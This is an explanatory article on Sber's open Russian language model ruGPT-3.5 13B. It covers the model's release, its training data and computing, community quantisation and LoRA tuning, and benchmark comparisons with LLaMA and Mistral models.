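# ruGPT-3.5 13B, Sber's open language model, and its role in the first GigaChat

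## What is ruGPT-3.5 13B, and when did Sber release it?

ruGPT-3.5 13B is a large language model for Russian with about 13 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Its maker is Sber, as Russia's dominant bank, Sberbank, now calls itself and its technology businesses. Sber announced the opening of the model in July 2023 under the MIT licence, a short software licence that allows commercial use. The model owes its place in the history of Russian AI mostly to GigaChat, the chatbot that Sber presented in April 2023 as a rival to OpenAI's ChatGPT. In the description that accompanies the files, ai-forever's *ruGPT-3.5 13B*, Sber called the model its biggest so far and wrote that it had used it for training GigaChat. (The name ai-forever belongs to Sber's account on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.)

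The "ru" stands for Russian, and "GPT-3.5" follows the numbering of OpenAI, whose GPT-3 Sber had set out to match for Russian in 2020. Sber trained the model itself on roughly 400 gigabytes of text. It is not a copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose parameters OpenAI never published. Its context length, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is 2,048 tokens (usually words or parts of words), or a few pages.

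### Base models and chatbots

ruGPT-3.5 is a base model, which means that Sber trained it only to predict the next piece of text. At each position in a training text the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares this prediction with the token that really comes next and shifts the parameters slightly, so that the right token becomes more probable. For a text of n tokens, the model's probability for the whole is a product of such predictions:

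p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training raises this product across the whole collection of texts. Nobody has to label the texts by hand, because the right answer at each step is the next token in the text. To write new text, a program picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

*Sber has released the Russian-language model GPT-3 Large with 760 million parameters*, a Sberbank post on one of its earlier models, explains why a task as narrow as continuing text is useful. In a conversation transcript, each reply continues what came before it, and on a question-and-answer site the answer follows the question. A model that continues text well can therefore do many jobs without special training, if a few examples of the job fit into its context.

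In the samples that ai-forever published with ruGPT-3.5, the model continues unfinished pieces of text. After "Gagarin flew into space in", it gave the year 1961 and went on to mention the Vostok-1 spacecraft and the Baikonur launch site. After "A neural network is", it wrote a textbook definition. After a line introducing a poem about a programmer, it wrote four lines about a man in a chair who keeps trying to write a love poem, without success.

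A base model may answer a question or just as easily continue with another question, since its training text contains many lists of questions. Developers address this with instruction tuning. They collect examples of requests paired with good answers, join each pair into a single text with markers that show who is speaking, and continue the same next-token training on these texts, often counting only the errors in the answers. After enough examples, the most probable continuation of a request is a helpful reply. Most of what the assistant knows still comes from the earlier and far larger stage of training.

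An instruction-tuned version of ruGPT-3.5 on Hugging Face shows the difference tuning makes. When asked about the highest mountain on Earth, it named Everest and gave its height as 8,848 metres. When a user asked how long a Galápagos tortoise can live and misspelt "Galápagos", it answered 100 years or more and repeated the misspelling. Sber did this kind of tuning itself to produce GigaChat, but in July 2023 it openly released only the base model, so anyone who wanted an assistant had to tune the model themselves.

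### Open weights and the MIT licence

"Open weights" means that the developer lets anyone download the trained parameters. For ruGPT-3.5, ai-forever's repository *ruGPT-3.5-13B* stores these in six files totaling about 52.6 gigabytes, which matches 13 billion numbers at four bytes each. The remaining files are small and contain the vocabulary and rules for splitting text into tokens, a few settings, and the description. The repository contains neither the training texts nor the code Sber used for training, so an outsider can run the model and train it further but cannot repeat Sber's work from the beginning.

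The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change, redistribute and sell the material. Copies must keep the copyright notice and the licence text, and the publisher gives no warranty. According to *Sber opened access to the ruGPT-3.5 model*, prog.world's English summary of Sber's announcement, developers may build the model into their own commercial products. They owe Sber no fee and do not have to publish what they make. Meta was more restrictive in 2022, when it offered its 175-billion-parameter model to researchers.

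Permission of this kind is valuable because few organisations could train such a model themselves. In its post on the 760-million-parameter model, Sberbank estimated that one professional Nvidia V100 graphics card would need about six months to train the smallest version of GPT-3, with 125 million parameters, and almost 500 years to train the largest, with 175 billion. Running a trained model takes much less computing power. In January 2024 the team behind MERA, a Russian benchmark for language models with a public leaderboard, tested ruGPT-3.5 on a single Nvidia A100 card, according to MERA's *ruGPT-3.5 13B* (2024). An A100 is expensive data-centre hardware, but a company or university laboratory can rent one by the hour.

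Sber has released many of its later models under the same licence. In September 2026 it announced GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning, a model that works through a problem before answering, and promised to release it under the MIT licence, as reported in Vedomosti's *«Сбер» выпустил первую в России открытую модель ИИ с режимом рассуждений* (2026). Two months later Sber released GigaChat 4 in two sizes, putting the 708-billion-parameter version under the MIT licence and restricting the 37-billion-parameter version to non-commercial use.

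### Earlier open models for Russian

Sber had been releasing open Russian language models since 2020. It began with small versions of GPT-3, which it trained on Christofari, a supercomputer with 1,200 V100 cards that it had launched the year before. It released a Medium model with about 350 million parameters and two variants of a Large model with 760 million, and tied the release to a competition. Entrants had to use ruGPT-3 to build a prototype that addressed a business or social problem. Entrants in a junior category had to build a program that could write school-leaving essays in Russian, history, literature or social studies.

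*A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Sber's developers and their former colleagues, describes a Small model with 125 million parameters alongside the Medium and the Large. A fourth model, ruGPT-3 XL, appears in the project's code repository, which has more than 2,000 GitHub stars according to Ecosyste.ms' *Russian GPT-3 models*. The XL has 1.3 billion parameters, according to *ruGPT-3 XL 8k*, the page for a later adaptation by the independent developer evilfreelancer. ruGPT-3.5 was ten times as large as the XL and about seventeen times as large as the Large.

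There was some reason to expect the extra size to help. Zmitrovich and colleagues reported average scores on Russian SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, of 43.8 for the Small model, 46.8 for the Medium and 50.5 for the Large. Scores rose with size but stayed far below the human score of 81.1, and three smaller models are weak evidence for what happens at 13 billion parameters.

Before Sber released ruGPT-3.5, Yandex, the company behind Russia's main search engine, had already released a larger open model for Russian. It published YaLM 100B, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on English and Russian text, in June 2022. Silicon Republic's *Russia's Yandex gives public access to GPT-like large language model* (2022) reported that the licence permitted both research and commercial use. Yandex had spent 65 days training the model on 800 A100 cards. Zmitrovich and colleagues,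 writing from Sber, called YaLM 100B the largest publicly available Russian model.

A year later, Sber offered a model of a more manageable size. YaLM 100B would take up 400 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, and even at two bytes it would need at least three of the larger A100 cards, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with 13 billion parameters was far easier for a small team to tune for its own purposes in Russian.

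### From the promise to the release

Sber announced GigaChat on 24 April 2023 and opened it to invited testers only, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Russia's Sberbank releases ChatGPT rival GigaChat* (2023). Testers had to sign up through a closed Telegram channel, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Sberbank Launches Own Version of ChatGPT* (2023). Sber's main selling point was that GigaChat handled Russian better than foreign competitors did.

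According to the Russian news site www1.ru, Sber promised in the same announcement to make public ruGPT-3.5, a 13-billion-parameter model that is one of the models behind GigaChat. The site quoted Sber's aim as "to accelerate the development of the open-source community" and of artificial intelligence technology.

That phrase is too general to show what Sber hoped to gain for itself. The company had been more specific in 2020, when Sberbank invited developers to build their own products on ruGPT-3 and report the results. Yandex had made a similar argument for YaLM 100B, saying that research would slow down if only a few large companies had access to such models. A national motive is also plausible. Sberbank had invested heavily in technology to make Russia less dependent on imports, Cyprus Mail noted, and Western export restrictions had made that aim more urgent. A Russian model that local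 firms can run on their own machines suits that aim, though Sber did not mention the aim in the reason it gave.

Sber uploaded the model and its tokenizer to Hugging Face on 2 May 2023, eight days after the announcement, according to the commit history of ai-forever's *ruGPT-3.5-13B* (2023), which logs every change to the repository. Sber edited the description on 3 May and 19 May, and then five times on 14 June.

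These dates explain why people sometimes date the model's release to spring 2023, but a commit date shows only when somebody uploaded a file. The owner of a Hugging Face repository can keep it private and make it public later, and the commits keep their original dates. The log therefore does not show whether anyone outside Sber could download the model in May or June.

Sber publicly announced ruGPT-3.5 in a press release dated 20 July 2023, along with an extended version of mGPT, which generates text in 61 languages. Sber also described ruGPT-3.5 in an article on Habr, a Russian site for programmers (post 746736), and MERA links to that article as its reference for the model. The article most likely appeared on or near the day of the press release. The best-supported release date for ruGPT-3.5 is therefore 20 July, almost three months after the promise.

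Other researchers soon used the model. Kosenko, Kuratov and Zharikova (2023) trained it and five other base models to follow instructions in Russian, and described the work in *Accessible Russian large language models*, published in Russian as *Большие языковые модели для следования инструкциям на русском языке*. The journal received the paper on 31 August 2023 and a revised version a month later.

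Sber opened GigaChat to the public on 5 September 2023, nearly seven weeks after it released the base model for anyone to download. Until then, the chatbot was still in testing. The openly licensed model files have hardly changed since. On 5 December 2023, ai-forever corrected the model's configuration to match its tokenizer's settings but did not change the parameters.

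## What was it trained on, and how much computing did it take?

### Architecture

ai-forever corrected the model's configuration file in December 2023. A copy, Hugging Face's *ruGPT-3.5-13B / config.json*, lists 40 layers, a width of 5,120, a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens and a context of 2,048 tokens. It also specifies the standard code for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, for loading the model.

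The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Every layer changes these numbers in two steps. The attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one, so that a pronoun's numbers, for example, can reflect the noun it refers to. The feed-forward step then transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers to predict the next token.

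ruGPT-3.5 is much wider than GPT-2 but has fewer layers. The largest GPT-2 had 48 layers with a width of 1,600, according to Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues (2022), in *mGPT*, the paper on Sber's multilingual model. They list the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with 40 layers and a width of 5,120. Sber therefore used GPT-3's dimensions with GPT-2's code. One difference from GPT-3 is that OpenAI made every second layer of that model "sparse", linking each token to only some of the earlier ones to save computing. The GPT-2 code links each token to all of them.

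The dimensions also confirm the parameter count. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a formula for models of this type. In the usual design, the attention step of each layer has four square tables of parameters, each as wide and as high as the model's width. The feed-forward step has the equivalent of eight more. That makes 12 × width² per layer:

12 × 40 × 5,120² ≈ 12.58 billion

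The model also needs a row of 5,120 numbers for each token in the vocabulary and for each of the 2,048 positions in the context:

(50,272 + 2,048) × 5,120 ≈ 0.27 billion

The total is about 12.85 billion, which agrees with the 12.9 billion in MERA's *ruGPT-3.5* (2024).

### The training text

Sber trained the model in two stages. ai-forever describes the text for the first stage only as 300 gigabytes from "various domains", while prog.world lists books, scientific articles and publicly available data from social networks. For the second stage, ai-forever gives 100 gigabytes of code and legal documents, while prog.world gives 110 gigabytes and adds Wikipedia. Wikipedia may account for the extra 10 gigabytes, or ai-forever may have rounded the figure.

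This was less text than Sber had used for much smaller models. Zmitrovich and colleagues report that Sber trained the earlier ruGPT-3 models on 450 gigabytes of Wikipedia, news, books and web pages. Yandex used 1.7 terabytes for YaLM 100B, according to Hugging Face's *YaLM 100B*.

Sber's description includes a chart of the dataset's structure, but the written part gives no percentages and does not name the book collections or social networks. Yandex's *YaLM 100B* gives more detail, listing news as 12% of the training data, books as 10%, social media dialogues as 1.5% and Russian Wikipedia as 0.5%. Because Sber did not publish the training data, outsiders cannot check whether it included questions later used to test ruGPT-3.5, or how much English text it contained, although Sber's page lists both English and Russian as the model's languages.

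### Removing duplicates and junk

One of the two ways Sber filtered the text was to remove duplicates. It computed a 64-bit hash of each text and kept only one text for each hash. A hash is a number that a fixed procedure calculates from the text, so identical texts always get the same one. Different texts will rarely share a hash, because there are about 18 billion billion possible 64-bit numbers. Comparing hashes is also much faster than comparing every document with every other.

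Duplicates waste computing and make a model more likely to memorise a passage word for word. This method catches only exact copies. If a website reprints an article with one comma changed, the hash is different and both versions stay. In *Megatron-LM*, Nvidia's Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) also removed documents from their training data if they were similar beyond a set threshold. Sber mentions no such step for ruGPT-3.5.

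The other filter used zlib, a common compression program. Zlib shortens a file by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier copies and giving frequent characters shorter codes. Sber compressed each text and discarded those that shrank the most or the least.

Compression greatly shrinks repetitive text, such as a page that lists the same advertisement a hundred times. It hardly shrinks text with almost no pattern, such as encoded data or random identifiers. Ordinary prose falls between the two because it reuses words and endings but keeps adding new content.

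ai-forever does not give the cut-off points for ruGPT-3.5. It describes the filter in nearly the same words as Shliazhko and colleagues, who kept texts that shrank by a factor of between 1.2 and 8. They found leftover code and similar debris below that range and repetitive passages above it. Sber may have used the same limits for both models. For mGPT, it also trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia articles from ordinary web pages and used it to separate high-quality documents from low-quality ones. Its description of ruGPT-3.5 does not mention a classifier.

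### Two stages of training

In the first stage, Sber trained the model for three epochs, or passes through the data, on 512 Nvidia V100 graphics cards (GPUs). This took about 45 days, or roughly 553,000 GPU-hours. In the second stage, it trained the model for one epoch on the additional data, using 200 newer A100 cards for about 20 days, or 96,000 GPU-hours. An A100 does considerably more computation per hour than a V100, so the second stage's share of the total computing was larger than its share of the GPU-hours.

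Sber used the software libraries Megatron and DeepSpeed to spread the training over so many cards. A V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, which the parameters of ruGPT-3.5 would nearly fill even at two bytes each. Training also requires several more numbers per parameter to keep track of recent adjustments. Megatron splits the tables inside each layer between several cards, which calculate their parts simultaneously and combine the results. Many such groups can work on different texts in parallel. Shoeybi and colleagues trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters this way on 512 V100s, in 64 groups of eight. Sber did not say how it divided its cards.

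ai-forever gives a sequence length of 2,048 tokens for the second stage but none for the first. Sber trained the earlier ruGPT-3 models on sequences of 1,024 tokens for three epochs and then 2,048 for one, and it may have done the same here. Shorter sequences save memory, and a final stage with longer ones teaches the model to use its full context.

### 300 gigabytes or 300 billion tokens?

ai-forever gives the size of the first-stage data as 300 gigabytes in one place and 300 billion tokens in another. These figures do not fit together. In the usual encoding, a Cyrillic letter takes up two bytes, so 300 gigabytes of Russian is roughly 150 billion characters, or slightly more because spaces and punctuation take one byte. For that to make 300 billion tokens, the average letter would have to be split into two tokens.

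Real tokenizers pack several letters into one token. prog.world's *GigaChat MAX*, an English copy of a later article by Sber, gives averages of 3.57 and 4.09 characters of Russian per token for two GigaChat models. At those rates, 300 gigabytes would hold about 40 billion tokens, and three epochs would come to about 120 billion. At the earlier ruGPT-3's ratio of 80 billion tokens to 450 gigabytes, three epochs would come to about 160 billion.

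The 300 billion tokens could also be the total over all three epochs. Sber has been inconsistent about this before. Zmitrovich and colleagues write that the earlier models were trained on 80 billion tokens, while Sber's notes on the Large model, copied by ecosyste.ms, have "80B tokens for 3 epochs".

The amount of computing is another way to check these figures. Sber's description omits the number of arithmetic operations used in training, but *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives a standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token, not counting parameters in the vocabulary and position tables. Two of the six make the prediction, and four calculate how to adjust the parameters.

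The cards' peak speed sets an upper limit on how much computing the training used. NVIDIA (2019) lists a peak of 125 trillion operations per second for one version of the V100. At that rate, 512 cards could perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in 45 days. No training run reaches the peak, because cards spend time moving data and waiting for one another. Shoeybi and colleagues reached about 24% of the peak on 512 V100s.

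Sber's own 13-billion-parameter mGPT, which has the same number of layers and the same width as ruGPT-3.5, is an even closer comparison. Shliazhko and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens in 22 days, also on 512 V100s. The table below shows what each reading of the ruGPT-3.5 figures would mean for the first stage. All operation counts are estimates from the formula above.

| Reading of Sber's figures | Tokens seen | Operations | Share of V100 peak | Days needed at mGPT's speed | Bytes of text per token, if the data was 300 GB |
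|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 GB of text, three epochs | about 120 billion | 0.9 × 10²² | 4% | 7 | 7.5 |
| 300 billion tokens in total | 300 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 9% | 17 | 3 |
| 300 billion tokens per epoch | 900 billion | 6.8 × 10²² | 27% | 50 | 1 |

The size of the text supports the lowest estimate, but the hardware supports the highest. At mGPT's speed, Sber would have needed only a week to go through 300 gigabytes three times, but 50 days for 900 billion tokens, which is close to the 45 days it reported. The batch size and number of steps in the mGPT paper work out at about 630 billion tokens rather than 400 billion. If that total is right, the cards were faster than this comparison assumes.

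Someone at Sber may simply have written "300B tokens" instead of "300 GB". The description shows signs of hasty editing. It uses "Gb", which strictly means gigabits, and has a stray "4" after "zlib" that looks like a footnote number left over from a paper. The sentence about three epochs followed by one more at length 2,048 also appears in Sber's notes on the Large model and in an edit to the mGPT description, ai-forever's *Update README.md*, which gives the total training time as "n days on n GPUs". Sber evidently reused this text from one model to the next, so some of the details may not belong to ruGPT-3.5.

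But a typo in the token count would not explain why training took 45 days. The second stage also seems too long for the amount of data. Even if the A100s had been no faster than V100s, 200 of them at mGPT's speed would have processed about 140 billion tokens in 20 days, while a hundred gigabytes of code and legal documents probably contain no more than 30 billion. Sber has not explained the difference. It may have counted interruptions and restarts in the training time, or the gigabyte figures may refer to compressed files.

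MERA's two entries for the model do not settle the question, because they repeat ai-forever's wording. The available information only narrows the computing used in the first stage to between 10²² and 7 × 10²² operations. Even the top of that range is below 10²³, the threshold for the list of large models that Rahman, Owen and You compiled for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024).

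The range matters for judging how well Sber trained the model. A common rule of thumb since 2022 is that a given amount of computing is best used to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for ruGPT-3.5. By that rule, the model would have been too large for its data if it was trained on 120 billion tokens, many of them repeated, and would have had more than enough data with 900 billion.

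### The perplexity of 8.8

The only measure of quality in Sber's description is a perplexity of "around 8.8 for Russian" after the final training. To calculate perplexity, a developer runs the model over a test text and records the probability it gave to each token that really came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens in the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 8.8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8.8 equally likely tokens.

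Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. Longer tokens are harder to predict because each one contains more of the text. For example, suppose two models predict Russian equally well, but their tokenizers average 3.57 and 4.09 characters per token, as those of the two GigaChat models do. If the first model has a perplexity of 8.8, the second will have one of about 12. When Shliazhko and colleagues compared tokenizers for mGPT, they avoided this problem by calculating perplexity per character instead of per token.

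Perplexity also depends on the test text, since legal boilerplate is easier to predict than poetry, and on how the developer feeds that text to the model. *ruGPT3XL-8k*, the Hugging Face page for an extended version of Sber's XL model, lists the model's perplexity on a set of news articles as 11.77 with a context of 2,048 tokens and 13.00 with 8,192.

ruGPT-3.5 had a perplexity of 8.8, compared with 13.6 for Sber's Large model. Both models have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, so the drop would be a big improvement if Sber tested them on the same text. Sber did not identify the test text for ruGPT-3.5, however, and some of the drop may come from easier text.

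## What did Russian developers make of it, and how well did it perform?

### Versions for home computers

The files Sber published take up 52.6 gigabytes, far more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on Nvidia's RTX 4090, the best consumer graphics card of the time. Volunteers soon made smaller versions. Storing each parameter in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the size with hardly any loss of accuracy. The 16-bit file in iashchak's *ruGPT-3.5-13B-ggml*, published on Hugging Face, takes up 26.2 gigabytes, which was still slightly too large for the card.

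Developers also used quantisation, which stores the parameters with even fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, too few for a single scale to cover the whole model accurately, so the program divides the parameters into small blocks, gives each block its own scale, and rounds each parameter to the nearest of the 16 steps on that scale. The rounding does some harm, but less than one might expect. prog.world's *How to (Quickly) Make a Russian Local ChatGPT*, an English copy of an article from the Saiga project, explains that most parameters of a trained model lie close to zero, so 8 bits are more than enough. It also gives the rule of thumb that an 8-bit model needs about as many gigabytes as it has billions of parameters.

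The files for ruGPT-3.5 fit that rule. Gaivoronsky's 8-bit version, *ruGPT-3.5-13B-8bit*, is 13.4 gigabytes, and iashchak's 4-bit version is 7.42 gigabytes. Four bits per parameter would come to about 6.4 gigabytes, and the scales account for most of the rest. iashchak's files were for ggml, Georgi Gerganov's library for running language models on ordinary processors. With them, a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could run the model without a special graphics card, though slowly.

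On 17 August 2023, alkiv (2023), in *rugpt 3.5 ggml model*, asked on Sber's model page for a version that would run in 8 gigabytes of video memory. The 4-bit file would only just fit, and while generating text the model also has to store two rows of 5,120 numbers for every earlier token in each of its 40 layers. At two bytes per number and the full 2,048 tokens, that adds about 1.7 gigabytes, so part of the model would have to stay in the computer's ordinary memory.

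Six days later another user, NikolayKozloff, thanked Gaivoronsky for a 16-bit version and asked how to quantise it for ggml. A user called le0in tried the files in oblivious's *ruGPT-3.5-13B-GGUF* and complained that the model repeated itself and kept generating text without stopping. The conversion may have been at fault, but base models often do this. A few posts like these cannot show what Russian developers in general thought of the model.

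### GigaSaiga and the LoRA tutorial

The smaller files still contained only a base model. Saiga, a Russian community project led by the developer Ilya Gusev, turned it into an assistant called GigaSaiga.

Gusev's team began collecting training examples in March 2023, before ruGPT-3.5 came out. It copied the method of Stanford's Alpaca project, which had used an OpenAI model to write both the requests and the answers. The team generated both in Russian with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, and had a first dataset within four days. It later expanded this to about 30,000 examples and added other collections.

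GigaSaiga is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. If W is one of the model's tables of parameters, LoRA adds the product of two narrow tables, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

The rank r is the width of the narrow tables, and α is a fixed number that sets how strongly they affect the result. If W is a square table 5,120 numbers wide, it has about 26 million parameters. With a rank of 16, B and A together have about 164,000, or 160 times fewer. Training therefore needs much less memory, because the program tracks adjustments only for B and A.

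The GigaSaiga repository, IlyaGusev's *gigasaiga_lora*, takes up 29.3 megabytes. The adapter is 26.2 megabytes of that, or about 6.5 million parameters at four bytes each. That is about one for every 2,000 parameters in ruGPT-3.5.

In October 2023 the developer evilfreelancer published a tutorial, *Training ruGPT-3.5 13B with LoRA* (EvilFreelancer, 2023). Its stated aim was to reproduce GigaSaiga's success and document each step for Russian-speaking developers. In the code's introduction, evilfreelancer thanks Sber's team for "groundbreaking work" and for laying a solid foundation.

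*Additional training ruGPT-3.5 13B with LoRA*, prog.world's English copy of the tutorial, starts by downloading seven datasets from the Saiga project and combining them into about 59,000 chats, with almost 3,000 more for checking progress. GigaSaiga had used all of these datasets except one, which contains role-playing conversations.

The training program then loads ruGPT-3.5 in 8-bit form and trains the adapter on top of it. evilfreelancer went through the chats once, cutting each off at 1,000 tokens and updating the adapter after every 256 chats, for about 230 updates in total. This took around 26 hours on one RTX 4090 and used 19 gigabytes of its memory. Hugging Face's *ruGPT-3.5-13B / Saiga2* lists a training time of just under 17 hours on the same kind of card for a later adapter trained on Saiga data.

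Making a quantised version was harder. evilfreelancer first had to merge the adapter into the base model, but Saiga's merging script did not work with ruGPT-3.5. The script was written for LLaMA, Meta's family of open models, whose code keeps separate tables for parts of the attention step that GPT-2's code combines into one. evilfreelancer rewrote the script. The merge took 10 to 15 minutes but needed about 60 gigabytes of RAM. Converting the result into five quantised formats took another half hour.

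By that time Russian developers were already building many of their tools around LLaMA. Gusev had not expected this, because Russian made up less than 1% of LLaMA's training data. Meta had removed nearly all languages except English and had kept Russian only in the Wikipedia part. Gusev tried the model before ruGPT-3.5 came out, because users asked for it, and found that it worked better than every Russian base model then available.

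Gusev's team compared GigaSaiga and six other Saiga models with gpt-3.5-turbo on 176 tasks, paying workers on the crowdsourcing site Toloka to choose the better answer. Five people judged each pair. According to prog.world's copy of his article, GigaSaiga did worst of the seven, with 41 wins, 4 draws and 131 losses. The version built on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters won 53 comparisons, and the one with 13 billion won 70. With so few tasks, the 12-win gap between GigaSaiga and the smaller LLaMA-2 version could be luck, but the 29-win gap to the larger one, which is the same size as GigaSaiga, is too large for that.

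### A comparison by outside researchers

Kosenko, Kuratov and Zharikova, of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, the research institute AIRI and DeepPavlov, tested ruGPT-3.5 under more controlled conditions. They wanted to find out which open models a small Russian company could turn into its own assistant if it couldn't send confidential data to ChatGPT or feared losing access to it.

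Saiga's data posed a legal problem for these companies because OpenAI's terms restricted the use of its models' answers to train commercial rivals. Kosenko and colleagues therefore assembled a second dataset from three English collections with permissive licences. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote one, volunteers in the OpenAssistant project produced another, and the third, called chip2, consisted partly of examples generated by an open model. The researchers translated everything into Russian with an open translation model, which also translated programming keywords as if they were ordinary words and sometimes repeated a symbol endlessly when translating drawings made of text characters. They removed the affected dialogues by hand. They also kept English originals so that the models would not forget English, which brought the total to 250,877 dialogues.

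The study used two tests. In MT-Bench, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 marks the answers out of ten. The researchers translated the questions by machine and corrected them by hand. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability, so guessing would score 25%.

| Base model, tuned with LoRA | MT-Bench, Saiga data | MT-Bench, commercial data | Russian MMLU, Saiga data | Russian MMLU, commercial data |
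|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 3.65 | 3.20 | 30.18% | 28.58% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 4.19 | 3.51 | 35.91% | 29.68% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 5.04 | 3.64 | 42.60% | 38.86% |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2.35 | 2.18 | 24.91% | 25.55% |
| ruGPT-3.5 13B | 3.23 | 2.18 | 26.79% | 24.12% |

ruGPT-3.5 scored lower than all three LLaMA models in every column, including the original LLaMA with about half as many parameters. On MMLU it did hardly better than guessing. Sber's GigaChat service, which the researchers tested only on MT-Bench, scored 4.03, and ChatGPT scored 8.07. Gusev had a higher opinion of GigaChat. By his team's measurements, which he warned "perhaps should not be trusted at all", it was as good as ChatGPT.

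XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model from Meta with only about a third of the parameters, tied with ruGPT-3.5 on MT-Bench when the researchers tuned both on the commercial data. They concluded that the two were of comparable quality, but this holds only for that dataset. With Saiga's data, ruGPT-3.5 scored 3.23 to XGLM's 2.35, so it could make better use of good examples.

In the comparison on Saiga data, Kosenko and colleagues tuned ruGPT-3.5 themselves but downloaded Saiga's already tuned LLaMA models, so differences in the settings may have affected the scores. They tuned all the models in the commercial columns themselves, and LLaMA-2 13B still outscored ruGPT-3.5 there, 3.64 to 2.18.

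Using LoRA could also have held ruGPT-3.5 back. The researchers used a rank of 16 and applied the adapters to the attention weight matrices, which they list by name. Those names do not occur in the GPT-2 code that ruGPT-3.5 uses, so the researchers must have used a different setting for it, which they do not report. XGLM is the only model on which they compared LoRA with training all the parameters. LoRA did slightly better there and needed a quarter of the video memory.

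The result is more surprising given how little Russian text LLaMA-2 was trained on. Kosenko and colleagues put the amount at 26 billion tokens out of two trillion, but this is probably ten times too high, since Meta's own report on LLaMA-2 gives the share of Russian as 0.13%, or about 2.6 billion tokens. Even on the lowest reading of Sber's figures, ruGPT-3.5 was trained on about 120 billion tokens in its first stage, most of them presumably Russian. However, LLaMA-2 was trained on much more text overall, and a model can apply much of what it learns in English to questions in Russian.

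### Scores on MERA

*MERA* (Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader picture, testing 19 openly accessible models on 21 tasks. Many of the researchers worked at SaluteDevices, a Sber subsidiary, so they had no obvious reason to make ruGPT-3.5 look bad. The organisers keep the answers to the scored tasks secret to stop developers from training on them. The total score is the average over 17 tasks, leaving out the four on ethics.

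In January 2024 ruGPT-3.5 scored 0.208 out of 1, compared with 0.205 for random guessing and 0.887 for people. The table shows scores for some of the tasks, multiplied by 100. Mistral 7B is an open model from the French company Mistral AI.

| Task | ruGPT-3.5 13B | LLaMA-2 13B | Mistral 7B | Random | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ruWorldTree) | 24.6 | 70.3 | 81.0 | 23.0 | 83.7 |
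| Science facts (ruOpenBookQA) | 22.2 | 63.7 | 73.5 | 24.5 | 86.5 |
| Many school and university subjects (ruMMLU) | 24.6 | 56.3 | 67.6 | 25.8 | 89.0 |
| Simple arithmetic (SimpleAr) | 2.9 | 91.1 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (RWSD) | 52.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 51.9 | 83.8 |
| Total | 20.8 | 36.8 | 40.0 | 20.5 | 88.7 |

ruGPT-3.5 had the best score of any model on the pronoun task, but this means little because all of them were close to chance. Its total was slightly higher than those of Sber's older models, including the multilingual mGPT with 13 billion parameters, at 19.6. But on most tasks the older models were no better than chance either.

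In a second MERA test in September 2024, the model's total score was 0.213, which placed it 517th on the leaderboard. MERA had changed its set of tasks by then, so the small rise is not evidence that the model did better. On MaMuRAMu, a newer multiple-choice test similar to MMLU, it scored 0.226, again close to chance.

*GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by Sber's own GigaChat team, calls the performance of ruGPT-3.5 on MERA "subpar". It reports total scores of 0.213 for ruGPT-3.5, 0.404 for Mistral 7B, 0.67 for GigaChat 2 MAX, Sber's strongest model at the time, and 0.852 for people. On MaMuRAMu, GigaChat 2 MAX did better than people, with 0.864 against 0.796.

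### Is it unfair to test a base model?

Sber trained the assistant GigaChat 2 MAX to follow instructions, whereas the published ruGPT-3.5 is only a base model. A poor score for ruGPT-3.5 could therefore reflect the test's format rather than a lack of knowledge.

MERA's method removes much of this problem. For multiple-choice tasks, the program adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each possible answer and chooses the answer with the highest sum, so the model does not have to write anything. Fenogenova and colleagues chose this method so that spaces and commas would not affect the result. In many tasks, including the science questions and simple arithmetic, the model also sees five solved examples first, a pattern that a base model should be good at continuing.

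Like ruGPT-3.5, the LLaMA-2 and Mistral models in the table are base models, and they were tested under the same conditions. Mistral has about half as many parameters as ruGPT-3.5 but scored almost twice as high. GigaChat-A3B-base, a later base model from Sber, also scored almost twice as high, with 0.422 in the GigaChat team's comparison. In the study by Kosenko and colleagues, ruGPT-3.5 stayed near chance on MMLU even after tuning.

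A narrower version of the defence is more convincing. To do well on a test like MMLU, a model must know the right answer and match it to the right letter. A weak model may fail at the matching and score 25% even on facts it could state in a sentence. MERA's other tasks offer some support for this. In the September run, ruGPT-3.5 ranked 554th on MaMuRAMu but 186th on CheGeKa, which uses quiz-show questions that call for a written answer. In the January run, its word-overlap score on CheGeKa was 3.7, about the same as Mistral's 3.8 and LLaMA-2 13B's 4.3. The multiple-choice scores therefore probably understate what ruGPT-3.5 knew about Russian culture and general facts. The multiple-choice format does not explain why it got only 2.9% of the simple sums right, because those required it to write the answer.

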